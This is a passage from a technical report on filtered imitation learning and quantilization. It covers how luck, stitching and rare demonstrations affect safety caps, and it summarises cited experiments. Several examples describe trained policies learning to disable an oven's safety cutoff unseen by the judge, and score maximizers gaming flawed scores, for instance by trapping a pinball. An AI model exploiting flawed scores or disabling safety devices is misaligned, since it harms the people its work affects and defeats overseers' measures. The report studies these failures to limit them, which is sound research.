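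Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of chunking to the use of old observations. While a policy carries out a chunk of actions, it relies on an observation made before its recent mistakes. A policy that picks one action at a time from an observation k steps old has the same advantage. They prove that for smooth systems without randomness, errors can grow by a factor of 2^T over T steps for an ordinary policy, compared with about (k + 1)^(T/k) for the other two policies. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10^30 compared with 3 × 10^10. Both of those policies must be able to predict the demonstrators' actions accurately from old observations.

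The table gives these policies' success rates, in percent, on simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 tasks, and the others are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
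| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay beat chunking, although the delayed policy never committed to a sequence of actions. On the other tasks, a delay that varied at random from step to step nearly matched the performance of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that using observations of different ages averages out some errors, as combining several models does.

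Chunking's success in robotics is therefore weak evidence that chunking preserves a selection among whole plans. The trained policies rarely showed several distinct ways of doing a task, so these tests include few cases like the matching loaves.

In continuous control, the cap on probability ratios is also no longer meaningful for individual trajectories. If no demonstrator has followed a path one millimeter to the left, its ratio is infinite, even if the path is harmless. Block and colleagues therefore guarantee that, under their conditions, the imitator's states and actions are probably close to the demonstrators' at each time step. This limits costs that add up over steps and change smoothly. Their guarantee for whole trajectories also requires that the demonstrators' choices depend only on the recent past and change gradually with what they see. Either guarantee may not limit harms that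 depend on tiny differences, such as a collision that a millimeter would have avoided.

For systems that need constant correction, Zhang and colleagues propose adding random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions in some demonstrations, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The policy is then trained on examples of how the demonstrator recovers. Filtering tends to discard these recoveries, so a designer who combines it with disturbances should rank the disturbed attempts separately.

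## What happens when good outcomes are partly luck?

Filtering by outcome selects favorable chance events along with good actions, but a policy trained on the kept attempts controls only its actions. When the policy runs, chance events return to their ordinary frequencies. This can lower the score and can also break the 1/p cap on how much more common a harmful attempt becomes. The worked numbers in this section are original unless credited to a paper.

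### Bets that happened to pay off

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gambling task. The recorded players chose each of three actions equally often. One action always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses the other half, averaging −2.5. The third is a gamble that also loses on average, but it never pays exactly 1. Among the attempts that paid exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the first gamble. A policy cloned from these attempts therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes every attempt in which the gamble lost.

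A stricter filter can make this worse. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a risky action gives a reward of 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 10. Suppose people choose each half the time, for an average reward of 5.5. At p = 0.1, the filter keeps every attempt that scored 100 and fills the remaining places with attempts that scored 10. The trained policy then chooses the risky action 5% of the time and averages 9.55. At p = 0.005, the filter keeps only attempts that scored 100, so the policy always chooses the risky action and averages 1, although the attempts it learned from averaged 100.

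*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that aiming for a high score in a random environment favors actions with a high upper tail over those with a high average. Russo shows this with 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold for success improves the policy at first, then makes it worse than the original players. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable machine passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, but at 0.99 the rates are 1.5% and about 6%.

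Russo also describes a filter that avoids this by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeping each attempt with a probability equal to its rescaled score. Imitating the kept attempts exactly never lowers the average score. In the example with payoffs of 100 and 10, this filter keeps every attempt that paid 100 and a tenth of those that paid 10, so the policy takes the sure 10 in 91% of attempts and averages 9.2. However, the designer no longer chooses p, because the share kept equals the average rescaled score.

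Luck can also come from other people's actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high score in a game may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier method aims for the worst-case score instead, but it computes that score accurately only if the game has no other randomness. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives driving as a practical example where methods built for predictable environments struggle.

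### How much luck a filter can tolerate

Paster and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, a policy trained to aim for an outcome always achieves it. The condition is that, after any history, learning that the attempt will end in that outcome does not change the probabilities of the environment's next response.

For trajectory filtering, the outcome is that an attempt is in the kept fraction. The condition is then that the environment's responses never change the chance of being kept: V(h,a,e) = V(h,a) for every response e. If this is true, chance events are as common in the kept attempts as in all attempts, so a policy that copies the kept actions reproduces the kept attempts exactly, and the 1/p cap still holds. A deterministic environment always meets the condition.

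The theorem also requires the policy to have a full memory. An early draft omitted this condition, and Yang and colleagues refuted that version with a counterexample equivalent to the matching loaves.

Paster and colleagues state that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary for reproducing the kept attempts exactly, but not for always achieving the outcome, as the shortcut example below shows.

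Most environments are neither fully deterministic nor very random. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* bounds the damage when luck is rare. Suppose a task has T steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step. Let α be the smallest chance, from any starting situation, that a demonstrator reaches the target score. If the policy aims for that target and subtracts the points earned so far, then

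target score − policy's average score ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × T².

The paper proves the same bound for trajectory filtering. The filter's threshold replaces the target score, and α becomes the chance of reaching the threshold, which is about p if every attempt starts the same way. With ten steps and p = 0.01, a departure rate of one in 10,000 limits the shortfall to about 1 point out of 10. At a rate of one in 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing because the limit is 10.2 points, more than the 10 available.

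The 1/α term means that even a little luck matters if success is rare. Two one-step examples from the paper show this, here with ε = 0.01:

- A plain recipe always scores 0.99. A risky one scores 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. People choose each half the time. Keeping only perfect scores teaches the policy to choose the risky recipe every time, so it averages 0.01. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 raises the average to 0.98.
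- A good method succeeds 99% of the time, but only 1% of people use it. Everyone else uses a bad method that succeeds 1% of the time. Half of all successes come from each method, so the trained policy chooses each half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts. No other threshold helps, because the only scores are 0 and 1.

In the example with the good and bad methods, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.525 and the actual shortfall is 0.5. This shortfall comes mainly from the cap rather than from luck. People succeed 1.98% of the time, so filtering at p = 0.0198 makes the good method 50 times as common, and any rule with a cap of 1/p could use it at most 50.5% of the time. In the recipe example, filtering does much worse than the cap requires, because it raises the probability of the wrong action by the full factor the cap allows.

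### A shortcut that becomes 1,000 times as common

In these one-step examples, luck lowers the score but doesn't break the cap on actions. The policy copies each action's probability among the kept attempts, which is at most 1/p times the action's human probability. The cap can fail when a chance event comes before an action. The following example and derivation are this report's own.

Suppose that halfway through baking, the oven's safety cutoff trips with probability 0.5, whatever the baker has done. If it doesn't trip, the loaf always succeeds. If it does, the loaf succeeds only if the baker disables the cutoff, which one baker in 1,000 does. Each disabled cutoff does 1,000 units of harm, and the judge never finds out about the disabling or the harm.

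People succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005. If we keep every success and discard every failure, p equals this probability, so the cap should be 1/p ≈ 2.

| | People | Kept attempts | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff trips | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Baker disables the cutoff | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Loaf succeeds | 50.05% | 100% | 100% |
| Average hidden cost | 0.5 | 1 | 500 |

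The kept attempts stay within the cap, since their average cost is about twice the human average. But in every kept attempt where the cutoff tripped, the baker had disabled it, so the policy learns to disable the cutoff whenever it trips. Cutoffs still trip in half of the policy's attempts. It takes this shortcut 1,000 times as often as people do, and its average cost is 500 times what the cap appeared to allow in total.

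The identity that makes the filtering factors multiply to 1/p explains why:

1. On any kept attempt, multiply the factors by which filtering changes the probability of each action, and call the result A. Do the same for the environment's responses, and call that L. Then A × L = 1/p.
2. The trained policy reproduces the action factors, but the environment returns to its usual probabilities, which replaces L with 1.
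3. The policy therefore makes the attempt A = (1/p)/L times as likely as it is among people.

The cap fails for an attempt if L is below 1, meaning that luck made the attempt less likely to be kept, and holds otherwise. For the bakers who disabled the cutoff, L = 0.001/0.5005 ≈ 0.002 and A = 1/0.001 = 1,000. In logarithms, the unlucky event contributes −6.22 nats and the shortcut +6.91, which add up to the budget of 0.69. The −6.22 disappears once the policy runs, which leaves the shortcut's +6.91.

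In any situation h, the policy can make an action up to 1/V(h) times as common as people make it. This limit is 1/p at the start, but V(h) can be tiny after bad luck, so filtering selects most strongly in situations where people rarely succeed. The policy can therefore exceed the cap by any amount. If only one baker in a million disabled a tripped cutoff, p would still be about 0.5, but the policy would make that shortcut a million times as common.

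The example also shows why the condition in Paster and colleagues' theorem isn't necessary for success. The condition fails here because tripped cutoffs are far rarer among the successes than among all attempts. The policy still succeeds every time.

Russo proves that exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate and describes it as free of dangerous distribution shift. That is true of the score here, which rises from 50% to 100%, but it doesn't limit hidden costs. Russo measures how much the policy changes by weighting each situation by how often it occurs in successful attempts, which gives a change of about 1. The change is about 500 if each situation is instead weighted by how often it occurs when the policy runs.

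A real policy may not learn the shortcut reliably, because tripped cutoffs are so rare in its training data. In 1,000 recorded attempts, there is a 61% chance that nobody disabled a cutoff. In that case, the kept attempts contain no tripped cutoffs, and the policy has no example to follow in the half of its own attempts where one trips. If one baker did disable a cutoff, that single example may determine what the policy does.

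Even with plenty of data, the policy's behavior after a trip barely affects the training loss. A policy that disables the cutoff only 37% of the time after a trip has an average loss 0.001 nats above the minimum, but it fails in nearly a third of its attempts. Under Russo's bound on the effect of training errors, the success rate can differ from that of the exact policy by at most √(M × excess loss/2), where M accounts for situations that arise more often in use than in the successful demonstrations. In a deterministic environment M = 1, so an excess loss of 0.001 nats changes the success rate by at most about 2 percentage points. For the tripped cutoff M is about 500, so the limit is about 50 points.

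### Ranking attempts against others with the same luck

If luck comes before the attempt begins, the designer can rank attempts separately for each starting situation. Suppose each baker finds out at the start whether the cutoff has tripped. If the designer keeps the best half of each group, that includes everyone who disabled a tripped cutoff and a random 49.9% of the bakers who didn't. The shortcut then becomes only twice as common, which is within the cap.

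This doesn't help if the cutoff trips halfway through, because all the attempts started the same way. The designer could instead compare attempts that had the same luck throughout, which would again limit the shortcut to twice its human frequency. But this requires identifying every chance event and collecting enough attempts for each combination. Twenty independent yes-or-no events give about a million combinations. Comparing attempts this way also judges bets in hindsight. If a coin came up heads, the people who bet on heads look best, even if betting was a bad idea.

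Another approach subtracts the luck term in Pan and Schölkopf's split of the score. This leaves the average plus skill, so attempts are ranked by what their actions were worth on average. A gamble with a 1% chance of scoring 100, and otherwise 0, then counts as 1 whether it wins or loses, so it always ranks below a sure 10.

This solves the problem of lucky bets but not the problem with the cap. The table gives the adjusted scores for the oven example, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

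| Attempt | Share of attempts | Effect of actions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff trips, baker disables it | 0.05% | +0.999 | 1.4995 |
| Cutoff doesn't trip | 50% | 0 | 0.5005 |
| Cutoff trips, baker leaves it alone | 49.95% | −0.001 | 0.4995 |

Selecting the top 50.05% keeps the same attempts as before, so the trained policy still disables every tripped cutoff. Subtracting luck from the score doesn't make the selection independent of luck, because people who did the ordinary thing when their cutoff tripped still rank just below everyone whose cutoff never tripped.

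### Selection that carries no information about luck

To preserve the cap, the filter must keep the same fraction of attempts whatever the environment does next. In the oven example, a filter that keeps half of all attempts must also keep half of the attempts in which the cutoff trips. Two methods are designed to learn this kind of selection from data.

*ESPER*, which Paster and colleagues propose, sorts attempts into groups before considering their scores:

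1. One network assigns each attempt to a group. Training rewards it if the group helps to predict the person's actions, and penalizes it if the group helps a second network to predict the environment's responses.
2. The method calculates the average score of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the current state and the group's average score. The designer then asks for a high average.

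In the gambling task, the groups can be the three actions. A lucky gamble then gets the same low average as the losing gambles in its group.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with return conditioning, which trains a policy on each attempt's own final score and then asks for a high one. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns deliberately cautious estimates of the value of each action. Besides the gambling task, they used two games:

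- In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The player can win for certain with perfect play, or stack four pieces on the right and hope. Half of the recorded games came from a player who always did the latter.
- In a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the player wins by making a 128 tile.

The table gives the best average score of each method. The maximum is 1 in every task.

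| Task | Return conditioning, transformer | Return conditioning, simpler network | CQL | ESPER, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 figure for Connect Four is doubtful, because return conditioning reaches no more than 0.2 in that game according to the paper's text. In the game 2048, using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve return conditioning, which fits the theory that the problem isn't a shortage of data.

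ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the grouping it finds. Yang and colleagues also object that it doesn't account for randomness in the rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviors if they have the same average score.

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions its policy on a learned summary of each attempt and keeps luck out of that summary. When the policy runs, the method samples many summaries, estimates the average score each would lead to, and uses the one with the highest estimate. They prove that these estimates are correct if the summary contains no information about luck, the data match the real environment and training is exact.

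Their proof also has a consequence for safety. Under the same assumptions, a policy with full memory produces each attempt with exactly the probability it has among recorded attempts with the chosen summary. If a fraction q of all recorded attempts have that summary, no attempt can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the full set of recordings.

In the oven example, a summary that means "disables the cutoff if it trips" must include as many attempts without a trip as with one. Since 0.05% of bakers disabled a tripped cutoff, the summary covers at most 0.1% of attempts, and the cap is at least 1,000. The policy can still learn to take the shortcut every time, but the designer can see from q how far the policy departs from human behavior. A designer who wants a cap of 2 can rule out summaries that cover less than half of attempts.

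The published version doesn't provide this cap directly. Its summary is continuous, so no single value covers a positive fraction of attempts, and the summary is only approximately independent of luck. It also picks whichever sampled summary has the highest estimated score, however rare the behavior is.

Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the choice between the good and bad methods described above, with 1,000 recorded attempts and ε between 0.1 and 0.5. It came close to always choosing the better option, while return conditioning and filtering for successes chose both equally often. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the player sometimes slips sideways, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as return conditioning when the recorded player chose 30% of its moves at random, and better when that share was 50% or 70%. It also generally did better in simulated robot tasks with added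 noise.

### Scoring each action by its average outcome

Per-action quantilization doesn't favor lucky bets if its scorer is exact, because the scorer averages over everything that could happen after an action. A 1% chance of a reward of 100 therefore scores 1, which is lower than the score of a guaranteed reward of 10.

The quantilizer's 1/r limit on each action applies in every situation, however unlikely. At r = 0.5, it disables a tripped cutoff in one case out of 500 instead of one in 1,000. Its average hidden cost is 1, compared with 500 for the policy trained on filtered attempts. The limit still grows to (1/r)^T over T steps, but luck doesn't loosen it further.

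But accurate scores are hard to learn. According to *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work*, methods that estimate action values can handle random environments, but their guarantees rest on less intuitive assumptions about what their networks can represent, and current versions are often unstable and difficult to debug. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stable training among the advantages of imitation conditioned on outcomes, which avoids the "deadly triad", the unstable combination of approximate value estimates, estimates built on other estimates, and data from a different policy. CQL's results are consistent with this, since it solved the gambling task perfectly but fell well short of ESPER in both games.

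A simpler scorer averages the final scores of people who took each action, which avoids building estimates on other estimates. But luck can still inflate the average when few people tried an action. If nine people tried the gamble with a 1% chance of 100, there is about a 9% chance that at least one won, which would raise the gamble's average above 10. With 100 different gambles like this, each tried nine times, about nine will score higher than the sure 10. A system that always takes the highest-scored action will then almost certainly gamble.

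A quantilizer limits this mistake. If people choose each of those gambles once in 10,000 attempts, the nine misleading ones account for about 0.09% of human choices. At r = 0.1, the quantilizer takes them at most 0.9% of the time. This limit depends only on the model of human actions, so it holds even if the scorer is completely wrong.

In the oven example, that protection lowers the success rate from 100% to 50.1%. The lower rate is worth accepting if the rare action is disabling a safety device. If the action were a harmless trick that only one baker in 1,000 knew, the policy trained on filtered attempts would be better because the cap doesn't limit it.

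## Can choosing action by action beat the best demonstration?

Choosing action by action can beat the best demonstration. On the 100-choice wedding cake, the best of 1,000 human bakers would make about 66 good choices, while quantilizing each action at r = 0.5 yields 100. Choosing action by action can also combine good parts of different demonstrations, which researchers call *stitching*. The numbers below are this report's own unless the text names a paper.

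### Joining two good halves

Suppose two couriers deliver bread by electric bike, and both cross the same bridge.

| | Bakery to bridge | Bridge to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First courier | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Second courier | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

Combining the first courier's start with the second courier's finish would give a 20-minute ride. Filtering keeps or drops each ride whole, so every ride it keeps takes 40 minutes. If it keeps both, a memoryless policy trained on them picks a fast or slow half at random on each side of the bridge. A quarter of its rides take 20 minutes, but another quarter take 60, and the average is still 40.

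Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 can choose the fast half both times, but its scorer has to add the time each start takes to reach the bridge to the average time from the bridge to the customer. That average is 20 minutes, so a fast start scores 10 + 20 = 30 minutes and a slow start scores 30 + 20 = 50. Estimating each score from the next one is called *temporal-difference learning*. Averaging the total times of the couriers who made each choice would give 40 minutes for both starts.

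Stitching also works only if the human model's predictions don't depend on how the courier reached the bridge. A model that used the whole ride would predict that a fast start is always followed by a slow finish, so the quantilizer would have no fast finish to pick. Memory of earlier steps can therefore prevent stitching, even though a policy may need it to reproduce the selection of whole attempts.

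*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* gives an example in which filtering fails even with unlimited data. The records come from two groups:

- People in one group start at A. Half of them go to a junction, where they always take the wrong turn. Everyone in this group scores 0.
- People in the other group start at B, go to the same junction and always take the right turn. They all score 1.

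A system that starts at A should go to the junction and take the right turn. But everyone who scored 1 started at B, so the best attempts contain no example of what to do at A. A policy that aims for a chosen final score has the same problem, because nobody who started at A ever scored 1. A scorer that works backward gives the right turn a value of 1, which makes going to the junction worthwhile.

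*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from past events and a target score.

### Good demonstrations can be too rare to collect

Filtering can also fail when somebody could in principle demonstrate the best plan. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work* gives another example, this one without luck. At the first of H steps, people are equally likely to choose either of two paths. On the better path, continuing earns 1 point per step, but only one person in ten continues each time. On the worse path, continuing earns half a point per step, and half of people continue each time. Anyone who stops earns nothing more.

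A person on the better path earns at least k points with probability 0.1^k, compared with 0.5^(2k) = 0.25^k on the worse path. A high score is therefore usually evidence that the person took the worse path. A filter that keeps attempts with at least 3 points keeps about 0.8% of them, and 94% of those took the worse path. Only scores above about H/2 rule out the worse path, and people achieve them with probability at most about 10^(−H/2), which is less than one attempt in ten billion for a 20-step task.

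A per-action scorer needs far less data, because every step along a path presents the same situation. About five of 100 attempts take the better path and continue at least once, which is enough to learn that continuing earns a point and leads back to the same situation. A quantilizer with r = 0.1 and accurate scores can then take the better path and continue to the end, earning 19 points in a 20-step task.

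People would do this about once in 2 × 10^19 attempts, so filtering's 1/p cap rules it out in practice.

### A trained per-action quantilizer

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, turned per-action selection into a training method:

1. Train a model of the demonstrators' actions by behavior cloning.
2. Train a second network to estimate the value of each action.
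3. In each recorded situation, draw 100 actions from the first model, score them, and find the score that separates the best fraction r from the rest.
4. Drop the recorded action if it scores below this threshold.
5. Train a policy on the remaining actions by behavior cloning.

If the estimates and the cloning were exact, the result would be a per-action quantilizer that doesn't need to score anything when it runs.

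The threshold varies by situation, so the method keeps about a fraction r of the examples in each one, even where most attempts fail. Of the 100 bakers who soaked their dough, it keeps about ten at r = 0.1, chosen for how they handled the problem, while trajectory filtering at p = 0.1 keeps five.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove what they call a safe improvement result. With high probability,

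(1 − γ) × (gain in average score) ≥ G − 2 × [√(ε_Q/r) + ε_π × Q_max/r + γ × A_max × (1 − r + ε_π)/(1 − γ)].

G is how much higher the kept actions score than ordinary ones, averaged over the situations the demonstrators meet. ε_Q is the mean squared error of the scores, and ε_π is the cloning error after training on a fraction r of the data. Q_max is the highest value of any action, and A_max is the largest amount by which an action's value exceeds the average in its situation. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards.

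The last term accounts for the new policy reaching different situations from the demonstrators. At γ = 0.99, it subtracts at least 198 × (1 − r) × A_max. If the scores are exact, G can't exceed A_max, so the formula can guarantee an improvement only if the method drops less than about 0.5% of actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say the bound is probably much too pessimistic about this shift in situations.

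The result covers only scores that assume a demonstrator continues after the action. "Safe" here means that the average score is unlikely to fall by more than the formula allows. The result doesn't limit harm that the score doesn't measure.

### Early comparisons with filtering

The first comparisons date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded attempts at simulated tasks. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, quantile filtering beat top-% cloning on 10 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running. On one set of mixed-quality attempts by a one-legged hopper, quantile filtering scored 94.6 and top-% cloning scored 77.0.

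*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work* compared top-% cloning with TD3+BC and IQL, two methods that learn to score individual actions. TD3+BC maximizes a learned score but penalizes distance from the recorded actions, while IQL learns its scores using only recorded actions. Both depend on the same kind of scorer as a quantilizer, though neither is one.

One set of tests used a point moving around a plane with a wall. Some recorded attempts went from the start to a place partway along the route, and others went from the side to the goal, so a policy had to join the two. The value-based methods did better than top-% cloning. A harder version added attempts that led away from the route at the start, and TD3+BC struggled there too.

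On most of the D4RL datasets, TD3+BC and IQL beat top-% cloning, and the gap was especially large in mazes, where the recorded behavior was very random. The main exception was 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a simulated robot hand, which were good but covered few situations. TD3+BC was highly unstable on them, while IQL was steadier and performed about as well as policies that aim for a chosen final score. On 5,000 expert attempts at the same task, the value-based methods did well again.

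### Who continues after the action

As with the wet dough, the best action can depend on whether the scorer assumes that a person or the quantilizer will choose the later actions. In the 20-step example, people average 0.11 points on the better path and 0.5 on the worse one. If the scorer assumes a person will choose the later actions, the quantilizer therefore takes the worse path. It then continues at every step, because continuing is better than stopping, and earns 9.5 points instead of 19.

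That is still far above the human average of 0.3. If the scores are exact, quantilizing each action as if a person will finish the task never lowers the average score. Each choice is at least as good as an ordinary one when a person does finish the task, and the quantilizer's later choices can only improve the result. Assuming that a person will finish also allows some stitching, as in the courier example.

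Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested both assumptions in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Maze dataset | Top-% cloning | Quantile filter, demonstrator continues | Quantile filter, trained policy continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 57.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Small, diverse | 65.3 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| Medium, play | 0.7 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
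| Medium, diverse | 0.7 | 4.0 | 61.3 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Large, diverse | 0.3 | 0.7 | 12.7 |

Most of the difference in the medium mazes came from assuming that the trained policy continues. These are averages over only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

The opposite assumption, that the demonstrator continues, often did better in walking and running tasks. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, compared the two assumptions using a KL penalty instead of a quantile filter. On six datasets that included moderately good behavior, assuming that the demonstrator continues gave higher scores on five and nearly the same score on the sixth. On one hopper dataset, it scored 83.3, compared with 54.2 for the version that re-estimated action values as the policy changed.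 On random data, re-estimating scored higher in two of three tasks.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the losses partly to compounding errors. A policy tends to choose actions whose scores are too high. If the next round of scores is calculated as though this policy will continue, the overestimates spread to earlier actions. Training then favors actions that lead to these errors, as if they were extra rewards.

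Suppose all actions at a step are equally good, but their scores have random errors that follow a bell curve. The top tenth of scores will be too high by an average of 1.755 standard deviations. If each score assumes that the quantilizer will also choose the later actions, these overestimates add up. Over 20 remaining steps, they total about 0.35 points on a familiar route, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and 3.5 points on an unfamiliar one, where it is 0.1. The quantilizer would then prefer the unfamiliar route even if it were actually worth 3 points less. If the scores assume that a person will choose the later actions, the later errors mostly cancel out.

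Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this kind of overestimation when they reused the same data in each round, but not when they trained scores from scratch on separate data. In a small grid with one good square and many bad ones with noisy rewards, the first round of improvement gave the best policy, and in later rounds the policy pursued bad squares that had looked good by chance. Further rounds helped a lot when the demonstrator visited the noisy squares more and reached the good one less reliably.

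More recent work also finds that a policy needs something to keep it from exploiting its scorer. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) ran TD3+BC on nine walking and running datasets, varying how strongly the policy was pulled toward the recorded actions. Its average score fell from 66.6 in the range with the strongest pull to 41.9 in the middle range and 19.3 in the weakest. A chain of four policies, each pulled toward the one before, scored 79.9 in the middle range but also fell in the weakest, to 41.4.

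Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest re-estimating scores as the policy changes when the data are plentiful and cover many actions and situations. They often prefer to assume that a demonstrator continues after each scored action when the demonstrators are already fairly good but the data cover fewer actions and situations. The human pen data fit the second description.

### Recent work on stitching

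Later experiments question whether stitching requires temporal-difference learning. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes around a grid, using the agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations. In one test, the agents had to move three boxes after training only on tasks with one of the three already in place. Most methods did well, including some that learn from complete outcomes without working backward. A network can apparently connect separate attempts by treating similar situations alike. Larger networks made more difference than the choice of learning method.

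In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict later situations from earlier ones, so that it represents situations close together in time in similar ways. On average, behavior cloning with this addition did better than the other methods they tested at reaching goals that required stitching together parts of different demonstrations.

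Another approach adds useful parts of imperfect attempts to the training data. A robot that pours tea into the wrong cup may still have picked up the teapot correctly. In *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2025) search imperfect attempts for situations that resemble those in expert demonstrations, then train on the steps that led to them along with the expert data.

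Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, go further and create the missing actions:

1. Find a recorded situation from which a short link to another attempt would lead to a quicker success. The starting situation can come from a failed attempt.
2. Generate several short action sequences that might make the link.
3. Use a second network to predict whether each sequence reaches its target, and discard those that probably don't.
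4. Train a policy on the accepted links together with the original data.

On real robots, this method raised the success rate over the best alternative by 24 percentage points for folding sweaters and 18 for loading a dish rack. The other policies often got stuck repeating an inefficient motion from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. When the demonstrations were close to optimal, the method gained at most four points over plain cloning.

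Checking the links was essential. In a simulated task called Transport, adding the same number of links without this check (step 3) cut the success rate from 53.2% to 20.4%. But the check was imperfect. When Ren and colleagues replayed accepted links in three simulated tasks, only 61% to 78% ended within 5 cm of the target.

### Plans that nobody has carried out

Suppose each courier's slow half included a 20-minute stop to let the bike's motor cool. Every recorded ride then includes a stop, but the joined ride has none. If the motor catches fire without a stop, thousands of safe rides in the records would not reveal the danger. A scorer that measures only delivery time would rank the joined ride first.

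The records left out the motor's temperature. If they had included it, the couriers' situations at the bridge would no longer look the same, since one arrived with a hot motor and the other with a cool one. The scorer could still make the same mistake, but the human model would at least predict that people with a hot motor always stop.

Evidence from human attempts carries over to a plan that combines actions from different attempts if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step and the recorded situation includes everything that affects the harm. A designer who doesn't know what the harm is can hardly check either condition.

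Filtering avoids the problem only if the trained policy has enough memory. A memoryless policy trained on both rides skips both stops a quarter of the time, whereas per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 skips both every time.

Combining parts of different attempts can break safety limits even when the system is given those limits. *CORMA* (2026) tested this by removing from the training data every complete attempt that met the limits, so that each method had to combine safe parts of different attempts. One method, CDT-MC, stayed within all the limits on only one task. Another, CORDT, combined safe parts on some tasks.

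A joined plan can also lead to situations that no attempt has reached. In another of Bortkiewicz and colleagues' tests, agents learned to move boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. The safest route was to move all the boxes to a neighboring quarter first, but agents sometimes took one box ahead of the others, which created an arrangement they had never seen. The temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time with one box and never with four.

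The check in *NEEDLEWORK* tests whether a link reaches its target, so a plan whose links all pass could still be harmful. A designer could instead ask people to carry out promising joined plans under supervision. The courier who tries the 20-minute ride would notice the motor overheating. Any plans that went well would become demonstrations that filtering could select.

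## What do experiments with filtered demonstrations show?

Carey's 2019 experiments are the most direct test of trajectory filtering as a quantilizer. They compare filtered imitation with plain imitation and with systems that maximize a flawed score. Later studies of robots and software agents are mostly about raising success rates, but some compare dropping whole attempts with dropping single steps. Calculations in this section are original unless credited to a paper.

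### Three games with flawed scores

Carey changed three standard simulated tasks so that the score no longer matched the true goal. The last column shows what a reinforcement-learning system did when it maximized the score.

| Task | Human attempts | Score | True goal | Behavior of the score maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
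| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball indefinitely |

Carey played all the Mountain Car attempts and recorded the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer in about four hours. Their separate Hopper totals add up to 3,735, not 3,835. The pinball attempts came from a public collection of Atari games played by people.

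For each task, Carey trained policies on the top fraction p of the attempts, using several values of p. The paper's text gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results chart lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The main positive result is for p = 0.01.

Filtered imitation beat the score maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, it did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so its advantage over the maximizers in those two tasks came from imitating people, not from filtering the demonstrations.

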